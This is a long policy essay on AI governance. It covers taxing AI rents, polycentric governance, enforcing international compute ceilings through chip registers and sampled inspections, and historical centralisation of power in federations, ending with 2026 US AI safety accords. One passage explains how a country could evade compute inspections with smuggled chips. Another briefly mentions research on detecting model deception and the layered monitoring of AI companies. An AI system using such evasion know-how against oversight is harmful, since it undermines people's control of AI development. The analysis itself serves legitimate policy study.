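Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, and companies still drill. Since 2022 its special petroleum tax has been a cash-flow tax of the kind described above, with refunds for losses. The national government invests its oil income abroad in a fund now worth around $2 trillion and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3 percent a year. Because the money goes to the national government, a fishing town near the oil fields gets schools much like those in the rest of the country.

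Alaska owns the land under its biggest oil field. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, including $1,000 in 2025. People in Mississippi get nothing from it, which is the problem Musgrave's rule on uneven resources addresses. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would create a federal AI fund that could pay Americans directly wherever they live.

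Canada leaves resource revenue with the provinces and then offsets some of the resulting inequality between them. Under equalization, the federal government pays provinces that could raise less per person than the average, so that they can offer comparable services at comparable tax rates. Alberta has received no equalization payments since the 1960s. Its government doesn't fund them, but Albertans pay federal taxes that do, and many resent this. When the federal government tried to take more of the oil revenue directly in 1980, the reaction was so hostile that a later government dismantled the policy. In a 2021 Alberta referendum, about 62 percent of voters supported removing equalization from the constitution, which the province could not do alone.

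These cases support central collection and suggest establishing it early. Norway wrote its rules before most of the money arrived, while Ottawa tried to change the division after Albertans had come to regard the revenue as theirs. No level of government has a settled claim to AI rents yet, but California already collects income tax from the staff and investors of AI companies and will have more revenue to defend each year.

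Norway can tax oil profits at 78 percent because companies can't move the oil fields. An AI model can be moved, so the analogy with oil fails. Ohio doesn't own a model trained there and can't keep it in the state. It has a good claim to payment for the land, water and power used in training, but a weak claim to the rent from the model.

### Could the world collect AI rents?

Some people think AI rents belong to everyone, because developers trained their models on text and images by people all over the world, and because AI may put people out of work in countries that have no AI companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that imports its AI, with Britain in mind, and varies how much of the AI foreigners own. If they own all of it, the rent goes abroad and the importing country loses the taxes that displaced workers used to pay.

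The moral claim may be right, but some institution has to collect the money and decide how to spend it. The United Nations has no power to tax and depends on contributions from its members, some of whom pay late. The OECD writes tax rules but does not collect taxes. The World Bank has experience spending money in poor countries, but it gives rich countries more votes, so its board would not represent the world well.

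The nearest precedent for an international tax on AI is the deep seabed, which a 1982 treaty calls the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica can charge mining companies royalties and share them among countries, but it has yet to collect any from commercial mining. The United States never joined, and in 2025 it began taking applications for seabed mining under its own law. It could do the same with an AI treaty, and its absence would matter more because it has a much larger share of the AI industry than of the seabed.

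Collecting a tax nationally and spending it internationally has worked on a small scale. France has charged a levy on air tickets since 2006, and part of the money has gone to Unitaid, which pays for better access to medicines for diseases such as HIV in poorer countries. AI companies could also promise to share exceptional profits through what Korinek and Lockwood call windfall clauses. These clauses are voluntary, so a company's commitment is most valuable before it has such profits and becomes harder to enforce afterwards.

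The amounts per person would be modest unless AI rents become enormous. If rents reached $500 billion a year (an invented figure) and a world body took a tenth, it could give everyone alive about $6 a year. If it gave the money only to the poorest billion, each would get $50, which matters much more to someone living on $3 a day.

Even without such a body, a poor country can charge value-added tax on AI services that its residents buy from abroad. This raises revenue, but its own consumers bear most of the tax and the foreign owners keep most of their rent. To tax the rent itself, the country needs either a working version of the OECD's first pillar or the cooperation of the United States, where most of the companies are.

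Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which AI systems own most capital and use much of it for their own purposes. They propose taxing that capital directly, because consumption taxes would miss most of the economy. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. With different assumptions about people's preferences and how fast capital grows, it is about 11 percent. But their model has a single government, and capital that can run on any chip in any country would be easy to move abroad. A country that charged 4 percent on its own could expect to lose much of this capital to a country that charged 2 percent.

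## Polycentric governance and limits on compute across nations

A country that limits the training of AI models has the same problem as one that taxes AI capital, because developers can move to a country that does neither. Most of the benefit of such a limit also goes to people in other countries, so the power to set it seems to belong above the nation, but no government exists at that level. A worldwide limit would have to come from countries that are formally independent of one another. The theory of polycentric governance is an attempt to explain how such governments can act together.

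### Los Angeles and its many governments

In the 1950s, many reformers thought that American metropolitan areas had too many governments and wanted a single authority for each area. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren answered them in 1961 in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. They called the single authority "Gargantua" and described the existing arrangement as polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. Such centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and joint plans, and have some way of settling conflicts. Whether a given set of governments does this is a question of fact, and Ostrom and colleagues did not claim in advance that a polycentric arrangement would do better than Gargantua.

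They found a good deal of cooperation around Los Angeles. Towns readily agreed to help fight one another's large fires because any of them might have the next one. New small cities bought police patrols from the county at a set price per car, so each could decide how much policing it wanted without running a police force.

Air pollution was harder because no town wanted to pay the full cost of cleaning air that its neighbours also breathed, and its firms would have had to compete with firms elsewhere that paid nothing. So each town used the others' inaction to excuse its own. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that when costs and benefits are uneven, governments need an arrangement that covers all of them, with sanctions if necessary. For smog, this meant county districts at first and then a growing role for the state of California, but countries have no higher government to take on such a role.

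### Monitoring, sanctions and places to settle disputes

Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, spent decades studying shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Her paper *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* lists the features that long-lasting arrangements had in common. The users, or people accountable to them, monitored the resource and how people used it. Punishments started very low and rose for repeat offenders. People had quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, and most of those affected had a say in the rules. In a review of more than 100 later studies, two-thirds confirmed that lasting systems had most of these features and that failed ones did not.

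She and her colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which eight people shared a resource that paid less as the group used it more. The group would have earned the most by putting in 36 tokens. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, and they put in even more. But groups that could talk and then chose their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the possible maximum, after fines. In a related experiment in Colombia, some villagers faced an outside rule on how much they could take from a forest, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. They took more than villagers who had no rule but could talk face to face.

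In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009), Elinor Ostrom extended this work to a global problem. She argued that policies adopted only at the global level were unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and firms. She also thought that smaller units had their own reasons to act. For example, people who cycle to work get healthier, and a well-built house costs less to heat.

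A limit on training compute has few local benefits of that kind. It is also harder to monitor than fishing, where fishers can see one another's boats, because a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Her findings about monitoring and sanctions may carry over to AI, but her optimism about voluntary local action probably doesn't.

### Criticisms of polycentric governance

Polycentric governance can describe almost any arrangement. *Governing Climate Change Polycentrically* (Jordan, Huitema and colleagues, 2018) quotes Elinor Ostrom's list of possible governing units, which runs from a family or a firm to an international regime. *Polycentrism*, a short essay on a Tufts University site, accepts that every political system, even a dictatorship, has more centres of power than the phrase "the government" suggests. If so, calling AI governance polycentric does not help anyone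 decide what to change. Defenders can reply that the useful part of the theory is its list of conditions. On that view, an AI agreement should be judged by whether it has monitors, sanctions and a place to settle disputes.

Morrison, Adger and colleagues, in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, object that studies of these systems tend to ignore differences in power, which the systems' complexity helps to hide. In one of their examples, a United Nations scheme to reduce deforestation in developing countries, national governments and local elites got around the safeguards for indigenous communities and captured much of the benefit. Power over AI is also very uneven. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan as dependent on AI companies that are largely in foreign hands. Canada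 is formally as independent as the United States, but it has much less influence over how much compute anyone uses.

Polycentric governance may also work too slowly. According to Jordan and colleagues, the number of national climate laws and policies rose from 60 in 1997 to 1,200 by 2017, yet global emissions had still not peaked. Emissions might have been higher without those laws, and the more centralized Kyoto Protocol also did poorly, since the United States and Canada abandoned it. Elinor Ostrom herself expected that reductions might accumulate only slowly. Slow progress still helps with carbon dioxide, because every tonne avoided reduces warming. Whether it would help with a limit on AI training depends on how countries' efforts combine.

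### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the supply of a public good is not always the sum of individual contributions. He imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall in front of his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so nobody gains when one resident builds an especially high wall. For other goods, only the best effort counts, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine and the others don't need to find it again.

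The table shows what happens when three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9.

| How efforts combine | Example | Result | If the lowest adds 1 | If the highest adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Cutting carbon emissions | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Best single effort | Discovering a vaccine | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Weakest link | Keeping out the sea | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A ceiling on training compute is close to a weakest-link good. Suppose ten jurisdictions can train very large models, and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping to the ceiling for a year. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten keep to it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Over five years, the chance falls below 8 percent. For a 95 percent chance that all ten keep to it for one year, each would need about a 99.5 percent chance of doing so.

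The choices are probably not independent, since a war or a scientific breakthrough could tempt everyone at once. If the ten always made the same choice, the chance that all of them complied for a year would be 95 percent, but a failure would mean ten breaches instead of one.

The ceiling is also not a pure weakest-link good, because one breach does not make everyone else's restraint worthless. If each oversized run carried an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, limiting the number of runs to one instead of five would cut the total risk from about 41 percent to 10 percent. The ceiling also doesn't depend on the restraint of countries that lack the chips to exceed it, which is the best hope for an agreement with few members.

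Safety research benefits from more independent participants, whereas a ceiling on compute is less likely to hold as more countries become able to break it. If ten laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of finding a reliable way to detect deception by a model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. An eleventh laboratory would raise it to 43 percent. Governments therefore have good reason to want many independent centres for research and few for dangerous training. The difference is smaller once a laboratory has published its method, because every developer then has to use it, and careless ones may not.

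### Setting the threshold

Limiting compute involves at least five jobs: setting the threshold, counting the chips, inspecting the data centres, licensing large training runs and punishing breaches. The same level of government doesn't have to do all of them.

Existing compute thresholds trigger duties but do not forbid anything. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act start at 10²⁶. A developer can exceed either threshold as long as it does the required paperwork and safety work. Differences between thresholds cause little trouble when they only trigger duties, but if countries set different ceilings on compute, the highest would in effect become the global ceiling.

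A common ceiling therefore needs agreement at least among the countries that could exceed it. It also needs to be adjustable. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. A treaty that fixed a number and required every member to ratify each change would soon allow models as capable as those it was meant to prevent. Members could agree in advance to let a technical committee lower the number within set bounds.

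### Counting chips

Large training runs need many specialised chips, and few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips used outside China, and it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A handful of governments could therefore register most new chips as they leave the factory, without a global body. China also makes its own chips, so a complete register would need its cooperation.

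The lower the ceiling, the harder the counting becomes. An Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days and use as much electricity as a small town, so it would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ would need only 290 chips, which fit in an ordinary building. As better methods lower the sensible ceiling, the register has to become more complete, and chips sold before it began become a bigger gap.

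The United States has acted alone to restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

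If that forecast is right, national action can slow training in other countries without a treaty. But the rule limits who may use chips without capping the size of models, and it doesn't restrict what American developers train. It also gives China more reason to build its own supply of chips, which would leave more chips outside any American register.

Los Angeles once used its control of water in a similar way. It built the first large aqueduct into the region and made neighbouring areas join the city to get a share. Ostrom and colleagues recount that this caused enough opposition to block new projects that lacked consent. A coalition of cities then formed a joint water district, which built the next aqueduct, from the Colorado River. Rival countries are less likely than southern Californian cities to form such a coalition, but the chip rule gives Washington something to offer in a negotiation.

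### Inspecting data centres and licensing runs

A register shows where chips are, but not what they are being used for. To check this, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and that the developer keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and test whether the snapshots matched the record.

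The sample can be small. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those 10,000. This works only if nobody has tampered with the snapshots and the chips are on the register. A cheating country would do better to use smuggled chips, so inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres, perhaps by their power supply or the heat they give off.

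National inspectors could do most of this work within their own borders, but the United States and China would not trust each other's results. Argentina and Brazil had a similar problem, because each was worried by the other's nuclear programme. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks both countries. That fits Elinor Ostrom's finding that monitoring works when the monitors are users of the shared resource or answer to them. Two or three countries with large data centres could copy the arrangement without waiting for the rest of the world. But they would be more reluctant than Argentina and Brazil to let rivals in, because a data centre holds trade secrets and may also be used for military work.

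Licensing can stay with national governments. The officials who decide on a training run need to know the developer, question its staff and examine its safety plan, and they need courts that can stop the run. Other countries need evidence that no licence exceeded the compute ceiling. If a developer spread one run over data centres in three countries, their regulators would also have to compare records, since each might see only a third of the compute.

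### Punishing a breach

A national government can already use fines, injunctions and criminal law against a company. The fine needed to deter a breach depends on the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch a breach one time in 16, as in the Colombian experiment, the fine has to be more than 16 times the gain to deter a developer that cares only about money.

Graduated sanctions suit some breaches better than others. A warning is a sensible response to a late report or a faulty record, but not to a run far above the ceiling, because the first such model could already do the damage the ceiling was meant to prevent. Farmers who catch a neighbour taking too much water can wait to see whether he does it again, but inspectors who find an oversized run would need the power to halt it at once.

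When a government itself breaches a compute limit, other countries have to impose the penalty. North Korea is a discouraging precedent. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, and the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council two months later. The council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. The IAEA had found the problem but could not make anyone act on it. The council would be even weaker at enforcing a compute limit, since the United States and China could each veto a measure against themselves.

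The countries that control the chip supply could instead cut off a government that broke the agreement. Chips wear out and newer ones are much better, so a cutoff would hurt more each year. It would work against most countries, but less well against China and hardly at all against the United States. Each of those two would have to rely on the other's fear that the agreement would collapse.

### One global body or several

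In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to ask whether AI governance should be centralized. They argued that a single body can have more political weight and saves small countries from sending experts to a dozen meetings. It also makes it harder for governments to "forum shop", or take an issue to whichever body will give them the answer they want. China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, for example, gave governments another possible forum besides the UN and the groups that the United States and its allies prefer.

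But a central body is slow to create and hard to change, and its members have to choose between breadth and depth, because strict rules keep countries out and rules that everyone will sign tend to be weak. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because governments would be stuck with it.

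Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, more firmly support governance by many bodies. They reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA as premature and compare good AI governance to the internet, where traffic finds another route when one connection fails. They see overlapping efforts as natural experiments, some of which will succeed and others fail.

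That is a strong argument for research, testing methods and technical standards, where one success can make up for several failures. It is much weaker for a limit on compute, because compliance in one country does not make up for a breach in another. Similarly, Kerry and colleagues themselves say that no broader agreement on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

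A small agreement also eases the trade-off between breadth and depth. If only two countries could exceed the ceiling and each had a 95 percent chance of keeping to it, the chance that both complied would be about 90 percent, compared with about 60 percent for ten countries. The agreement could then be strict, because only two countries would have to sign it. But this depends on keeping large numbers of chips out of the other eight countries, whose governments would have no say in a rule that shaped their economies. Ostrom and colleagues would count that as a failure of representation.

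### Subsidiarity above the nation

The principle of subsidiarity can also apply between nations and international bodies. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch (2016), in *Subsidiarity in Global Governance*, treat it as a presumption that powers should stay at the lower level unless there are good reasons to move them up. The strong version requires exceptional reasons, which don't include greater efficiency, while the weak version requires only that the higher level would do better. They recommend the strong version as the general rule for global governance, because people can govern themselves more meaningfully at a smaller scale and most international institutions represent the world's population badly. They accept the weak version for international security and direct cross-border harm.

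A ceiling on dangerous training runs fits that exception. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch add that the exception should cover only the core of such a field. A body that verified a compute limit would therefore have no authority over hiring software or AI tutors, even if its staff learned a lot about them. This safeguard is useful because a country might accept foreign inspectors more readily if it knew they could look into only one thing.

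They also expect powerful states to resist subsidiarity when a regime benefits them by restraining other countries. The American chip rule, for example, controls what data centres in other countries may do for their customers. No principle of subsidiarity protects those countries, because the United States acts through licences for its technology rather than through an international body that they could challenge.

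### What international bodies can do in 2026

No international body can currently limit anyone's compute. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel is to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The summary should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The panel has no right to enter a data centre or demand a developer's records.

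The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy, and scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue cannot make binding rules, and both it and the panel are limited to non-military AI. This limit seriously restricts any future work on compute, because the same chips can train both civilian and military AI.

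The United States has opposed giving such bodies more power. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, though the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. According to CERRE, the countries it calls middle powers favour international harmonization and non-binding rules. These countries have enough votes to pass resolutions at the UN, but they have few of the chips used for AI.

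Government AI institutes from several countries have jointly tested models through a network that began in 2024, since a good testing method helps everybody. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no limit on training. It also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

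The scientific panel could still help with the first of the five jobs. If the United States and China negotiated a ceiling on compute, each would suspect the other of choosing a number that suited its own developers. An assessment of what models can do at a given level of compute, prepared by scientists from many countries, would give both governments a starting point that neither had written.

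## Why powers move to the centre in crises and after new technology

Countries have not let an international body limit their compute, but within federations, powers have moved to the central government many times, often during a war or soon after a new technology spread. If AI caused a crisis, a federal government might take on new powers and keep them afterwards. Whether that would be a mistake depends on why the powers moved.

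### Four explanations

The most innocent explanation is that technology widens spillovers. Before people had cars, a road mostly served its own county. Wallis and Oates (1988) found in *Decentralization in the Public Sector* that the states' share of state and local highway spending rose from 2 percent in 1902 to 55 percent in 1952. They thought this made economic sense, because a highway system has to link localities and a single town has little reason to pay for those links.

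Crises can have the same effect for worse reasons. In 1961 the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued that the taxes people will tolerate limit government spending in peacetime. War makes people accept higher taxes, which later fall, but not to their old level. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect, and thought that it tended to make central government grow relative to local government. In 1987 the economist Robert Higgs extended the idea from spending to authority. In his "ratchet", agencies and court precedents created for an emergency outlast it because officials and the groups that benefit defend them and everyone else gets used to them.

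Johannes Popitz, an official in the German finance ministry, suggested in the 1920s that the level of government with the largest budget attracts functions from other levels, an idea now known as Popitz's law. The central government can tax mobile income and profits more easily than regions can, so it often has money when they don't. It offers them grants with conditions attached.

Finally, courts may read central powers broadly. Cogan argues in *The Budgetary Impact of the Abandonment of Federalism* that the original limits on the scope of federal spending in the United States no longer exist. The Supreme Court took a step in that direction in 1923, when it ruled that conditional grants did not infringe state sovereignty because states were free to refuse them.

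These explanations can all be true of the same event, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | When powers should move | Which powers | What might reverse the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider spillovers | As the technology spreads, with or without a crisis | Those whose effects now cross borders | A technology that makes the effects local again |
| Displacement and ratchet | Suddenly, during a crisis | Any that the emergency touched | The end of the crisis, but only in part |
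| Popitz's law | When central revenue outgrows regional revenue | Expensive ones | Regions gaining tax revenue |
| Broad reading by courts | After a judgment | Those the judgment covers | A later judgment or a constitutional amendment |

A good test would compare federations that suffered the same shock but had different courts, taxes or politics. The Second World War allows something close to this comparison.

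### Income tax in Australia and Canada

Before the Second World War, the Australian federal government and the states all taxed income. In 1942 the federal parliament set its rates so high that they left little room for state taxes, and offered grants to states that stopped taxing income. Four states challenged the scheme in the High Court and lost. The arrangement was supposed to end soon after the war, but in 1946 the federal government made it permanent. The states won a minor point in a second case in 1957, but the Court again upheld the grants. No state has taxed personal income since.

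Canada's provinces agreed to a similar exchange. They stopped taxing personal and corporate income until a year after the war, and the federal government paid them for it. After the war it offered to keep paying the provinces not to levy these taxes. Quebec refused and in 1954 introduced its own personal income tax. Ottawa then reduced the federal tax that Quebec residents paid. Since 1962 every province has set its own income tax, and Ottawa collects it for most of them.

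The table gives the federal government's share of all taxes. The earlier figures are approximate, and the Canadian figure for 2019 comes from Agrawal and colleagues.

| Country | Before the war | Near the end of the war | Recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Slightly over half | About 90 percent | About 80 percent |
| Canada | About half | About 80 percent | 45 percent |

Australia and Canada both fought the war, so the war alone can't explain why their results differ. Income was presumably no more mobile in Australia than in Canada, so wider spillovers can't explain the difference either. The legal power to tax income doesn't explain much, because Australian states still have it.

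The more important difference was whether the federal government cut its own taxes to leave room for state or provincial ones. Suppose a resident pays 30 percent of her income in federal tax and her state wants 5 percent. If the federal government keeps its rate, she pays 35 percent, and the state may also lose its grant. If the federal government cuts its rate to 25 percent, she still pays 30 percent in total and may hardly notice. The Canadian government did something like this. The Australian government did not cut its rates when it invited states to add their own surcharge in 1978, and no state accepted.

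This fits Popitz's law fairly well, because authority moved to the centre with the money in Australia and returned to the provinces with it in Canada. But Ottawa gave up the money for a political reason. Quebec's government saw its own tax as part of governing a mostly French-speaking society, and was willing to have its residents taxed by both governments until Ottawa gave way. No Australian state had a comparable reason to accept double taxation.

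Canada reversed only some of its centralisation. In 1937 its highest court, which then sat in London, ruled that unemployment insurance belonged to the provinces. In 1940 the provinces agreed to a constitutional amendment that gave it to the federal government, which still runs it.

### American radio, 1926 and 1927

Radio is a better test of the spillover explanation. A 1912 statute required stations to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. In April 1926 a federal court held that the statute did not let the secretary, Herbert Hoover, dictate a station's frequency or hours. The Justice Department agreed in July, and Hoover stopped trying. Over the following months about 200 new stations began broadcasting and existing ones changed frequency or raised their power, which left many listeners hearing two programmes at once. In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created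 a Federal Radio Commission to assign frequencies, power and hours.

The country was at peace, a court had just read federal power narrowly, and the new commission had no money to offer the states. But the interference crossed state borders, especially at night, when such radio signals can travel hundreds of miles. Illinois could not have protected its listeners from a station in Iowa.

But Congress may not have needed a commission with such wide powers. In November 1926 an Illinois court ordered a new station not to broadcast near the frequency that the Chicago Tribune's station was already using. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government could have created property rights in frequencies and let stations buy and sell them. State courts would still have struggled with stations in other states, so a national body would have had to settle those disputes. This justifies a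 federal role in deciding who may use a frequency, but not federal control over what stations broadcast.

The commission went further anyway, because the act required it to license stations in the public interest. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas broadcaster who prescribed medicines over the air to listeners he had never examined. Brinkley was a dangerous quack, but his advice had nothing to do with radio interference. A federal power to stop dangerous AI models could grow in the same way if officials began using it to decide which political opinions a chatbot may express.

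Radio also differs from the tax cases because the federal government did not take over regulation from the states. It already licensed stations, and the crisis gave it stronger powers over an industry that states had barely regulated.

### The long record

Measurements of centralization differ partly because they count different things. The table shows the federal share of all American public spending from *The Impact of the New Deal on American Federalism* (Wallis and Oates, 1998).

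| Year | Federal share of public spending |
|---|---|
| 1913 | 30% |
| 1922 | 39% |
| 1927 | 31% |
| 1940 | 45% |
| 1946 | 82% |
| 1957 | 62% |
| 1992 | 58% |

After the First World War, the federal share of public spending returned almost to its earlier level, but total public spending was still about 12 percent of national output in 1927, up from 8 percent in 1913. This fits a displacement effect in the size of government without lasting centralization. The Second World War looks more like a ratchet, because the federal share was still 17 points higher in 1957 than in 1940. But the United States was then spending heavily on defence in the Cold War, so the crisis had arguably not ended.

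Wallis and Oates instead attribute the shift in the 1930s mainly to grants under the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme against the Depression. Federal grants supplied less than 1 percent of state and local revenue in 1913 and nearly 14 percent in 1934. In *The Birth of the Old Federalism*, Wallis found that the financial and administrative terms of New Deal programmes explain why local governments lost ground and states did not. This is close to Popitz's law, except that the federal government was borrowing much of the money.

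Grants are hard to count because one government raises the money and another spends it. If grants count as spending by the government that receives them, then until the late 1970s local governments spent about as much on domestic programmes as the federal government did. The federal government was already spending more by 1940 if grants are instead counted as spending by the government that pays them. Wallis and Oates also stress that the federal government grew mainly by taking on new work, such as social insurance, rather than by taking over what states and cities already did.

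Fiscal data can also fail to show changes in the law. In *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019) scored Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States every ten years from their founding to 2010. In each of 22 policy areas, they scored who made the law and who carried it out, on a scale from 1 (only the central government) to 7 (only the states or provinces). They scored public finances separately. Five of the six federations became more centralized, and Canada became slightly less centralized. Every legislative change in Australia and Switzerland moved power towards the centre, as did 89 percent of those in the United States.

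Some of their results count against crises as a simple explanation for centralization. Much of the change came before or after the middle of the twentieth century, and more than three-quarters of the legislative changes were of a single point. Scores taken every ten years can't show whether a change in the 1940s came during the war or after it. Centralization was also mainly in legislation rather than in public finances, which fits poorly with Popitz's law. Environmental protection was among the areas that centralized most, as we would expect if wider spillovers were the cause, but so was social welfare, where voters' demand for equal treatment may matter more.

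The Regional Authority Index, developed by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues, gives nearly the opposite impression. It scores regional governments for every year from 1950 on their power over their own territory and their say in national decisions, and the average score has risen. The difference arises mainly because the index includes many unitary states, and countries such as France, Italy and Spain created regional governments or gave them more power. American states already scored highly, and their formal powers look much the same after Congress passes another law in a field it shares with them.

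Recent tax data also show movement away from the centre. Agrawal and colleagues report that between 2000 and 2019 the share of taxes collected below the national level rose from 40 to 47 percent in the United States, from 51 to 55 percent in Canada and from 51 to 53 percent in Switzerland. This is good evidence that central governments do not always gain, but weaker evidence that the American states gained authority. Federal tax revenue was unusually high in 2000, and Congress later cut taxes several times and borrowed more, which raises the states' share even if the states do nothing new. Stegarescu's *Economic Integration and Fiscal Decentralization* found a clear trend towards decentralization in rich countries' budgets only after leaving out social security, which is usually a central programme.

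### Authority and activity in 2026

The federal government has done much more on AI since the summer of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, have an outside auditor assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

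The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by that later date. The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

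Authority moves when a government gains or loses a legal power, and the accord has not changed any government's powers. It creates no legal requirements, and President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken its promise without violating a federal rule. California's SB 53 still binds the same companies, and the preemption bills that would limit such state laws have not passed.

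The response to this autumn's cyberattacks has also been mostly activity rather than new powers. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop. That month, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems. The federal government needs no new power to repair its own computers, but many of the likely targets belong to others, such as city water departments and private power companies. CISA, the federal agency that usually helps them with security, was missing from the White House's AI task force when *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) described the group in early November. Experts told Geller that the task force could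 struggle without CISA.

Higgs would have expected more from such a crisis. The restraint may be partly because the administration prefers cooperation to regulation, as Vice President Vance said when it announced the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Officials have also played down some of the danger. The task force and the companies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from recent AI discoveries about cryptography, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A few months is too short to refute the ratchet, but so far this crisis has not produced the transfer of power that a simple version of the theory predicts.

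Federal activity can still lead to federal authority later. The accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to put its measures into law. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). If Congress did so, it might well start from the audits that companies had already set up. State legislators might also hold back because the federal government seems to be handling the matter, which would leave less state law to defend when Congress next considers preemption.

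In 2026 the European Union moved some authority to the centre by enlarging the AI Office's powers of supervision. It did this through a package meant to simplify the rules. Central power can therefore grow without a crisis, and people may watch this kind of growth less closely than growth during an emergency.

### Safeguards against a permanent transfer

Dardanelli and colleagues found that institutions influenced how centralization happened in the six federations they studied, but did not significantly affect its direction or size. This gives little support to the hope that institutional design can prevent centralization. Six cases can't rule out that a particular safeguard works, and Canada suggests that at least some transfers of power are reversible. But the findings are a reason to look at what a safeguard does in practice rather than at its wording.

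Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, have a poor record in these cases. Australia's wartime arrangement was meant to be temporary. So was the Federal Radio Commission's licensing power, which was due to pass to the Secretary of Commerce after a year. Congress extended the time limit, then removed it in 1929. Even without an extension, the power would have stayed with the federal government. Sunset clauses do sometimes work. In 2020, Congress let a surveillance power from 2001 expire after renewing it several times.

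A sunset clause is a weak safeguard if the lower government can no longer do the job when the clause takes effect. The Australian scheme took over the states' tax offices as well as their tax, so a state that wanted its tax back would have had to rebuild its tax office. The three-year limit on preemption in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had a similar problem if states had dismissed the few people who understood frontier models. It would be safer if states kept some staff to enforce the federal rules in the meantime. The law could also make preemption depend on performance, so that state laws took effect again if the federal regulator failed to publish its audits on time.

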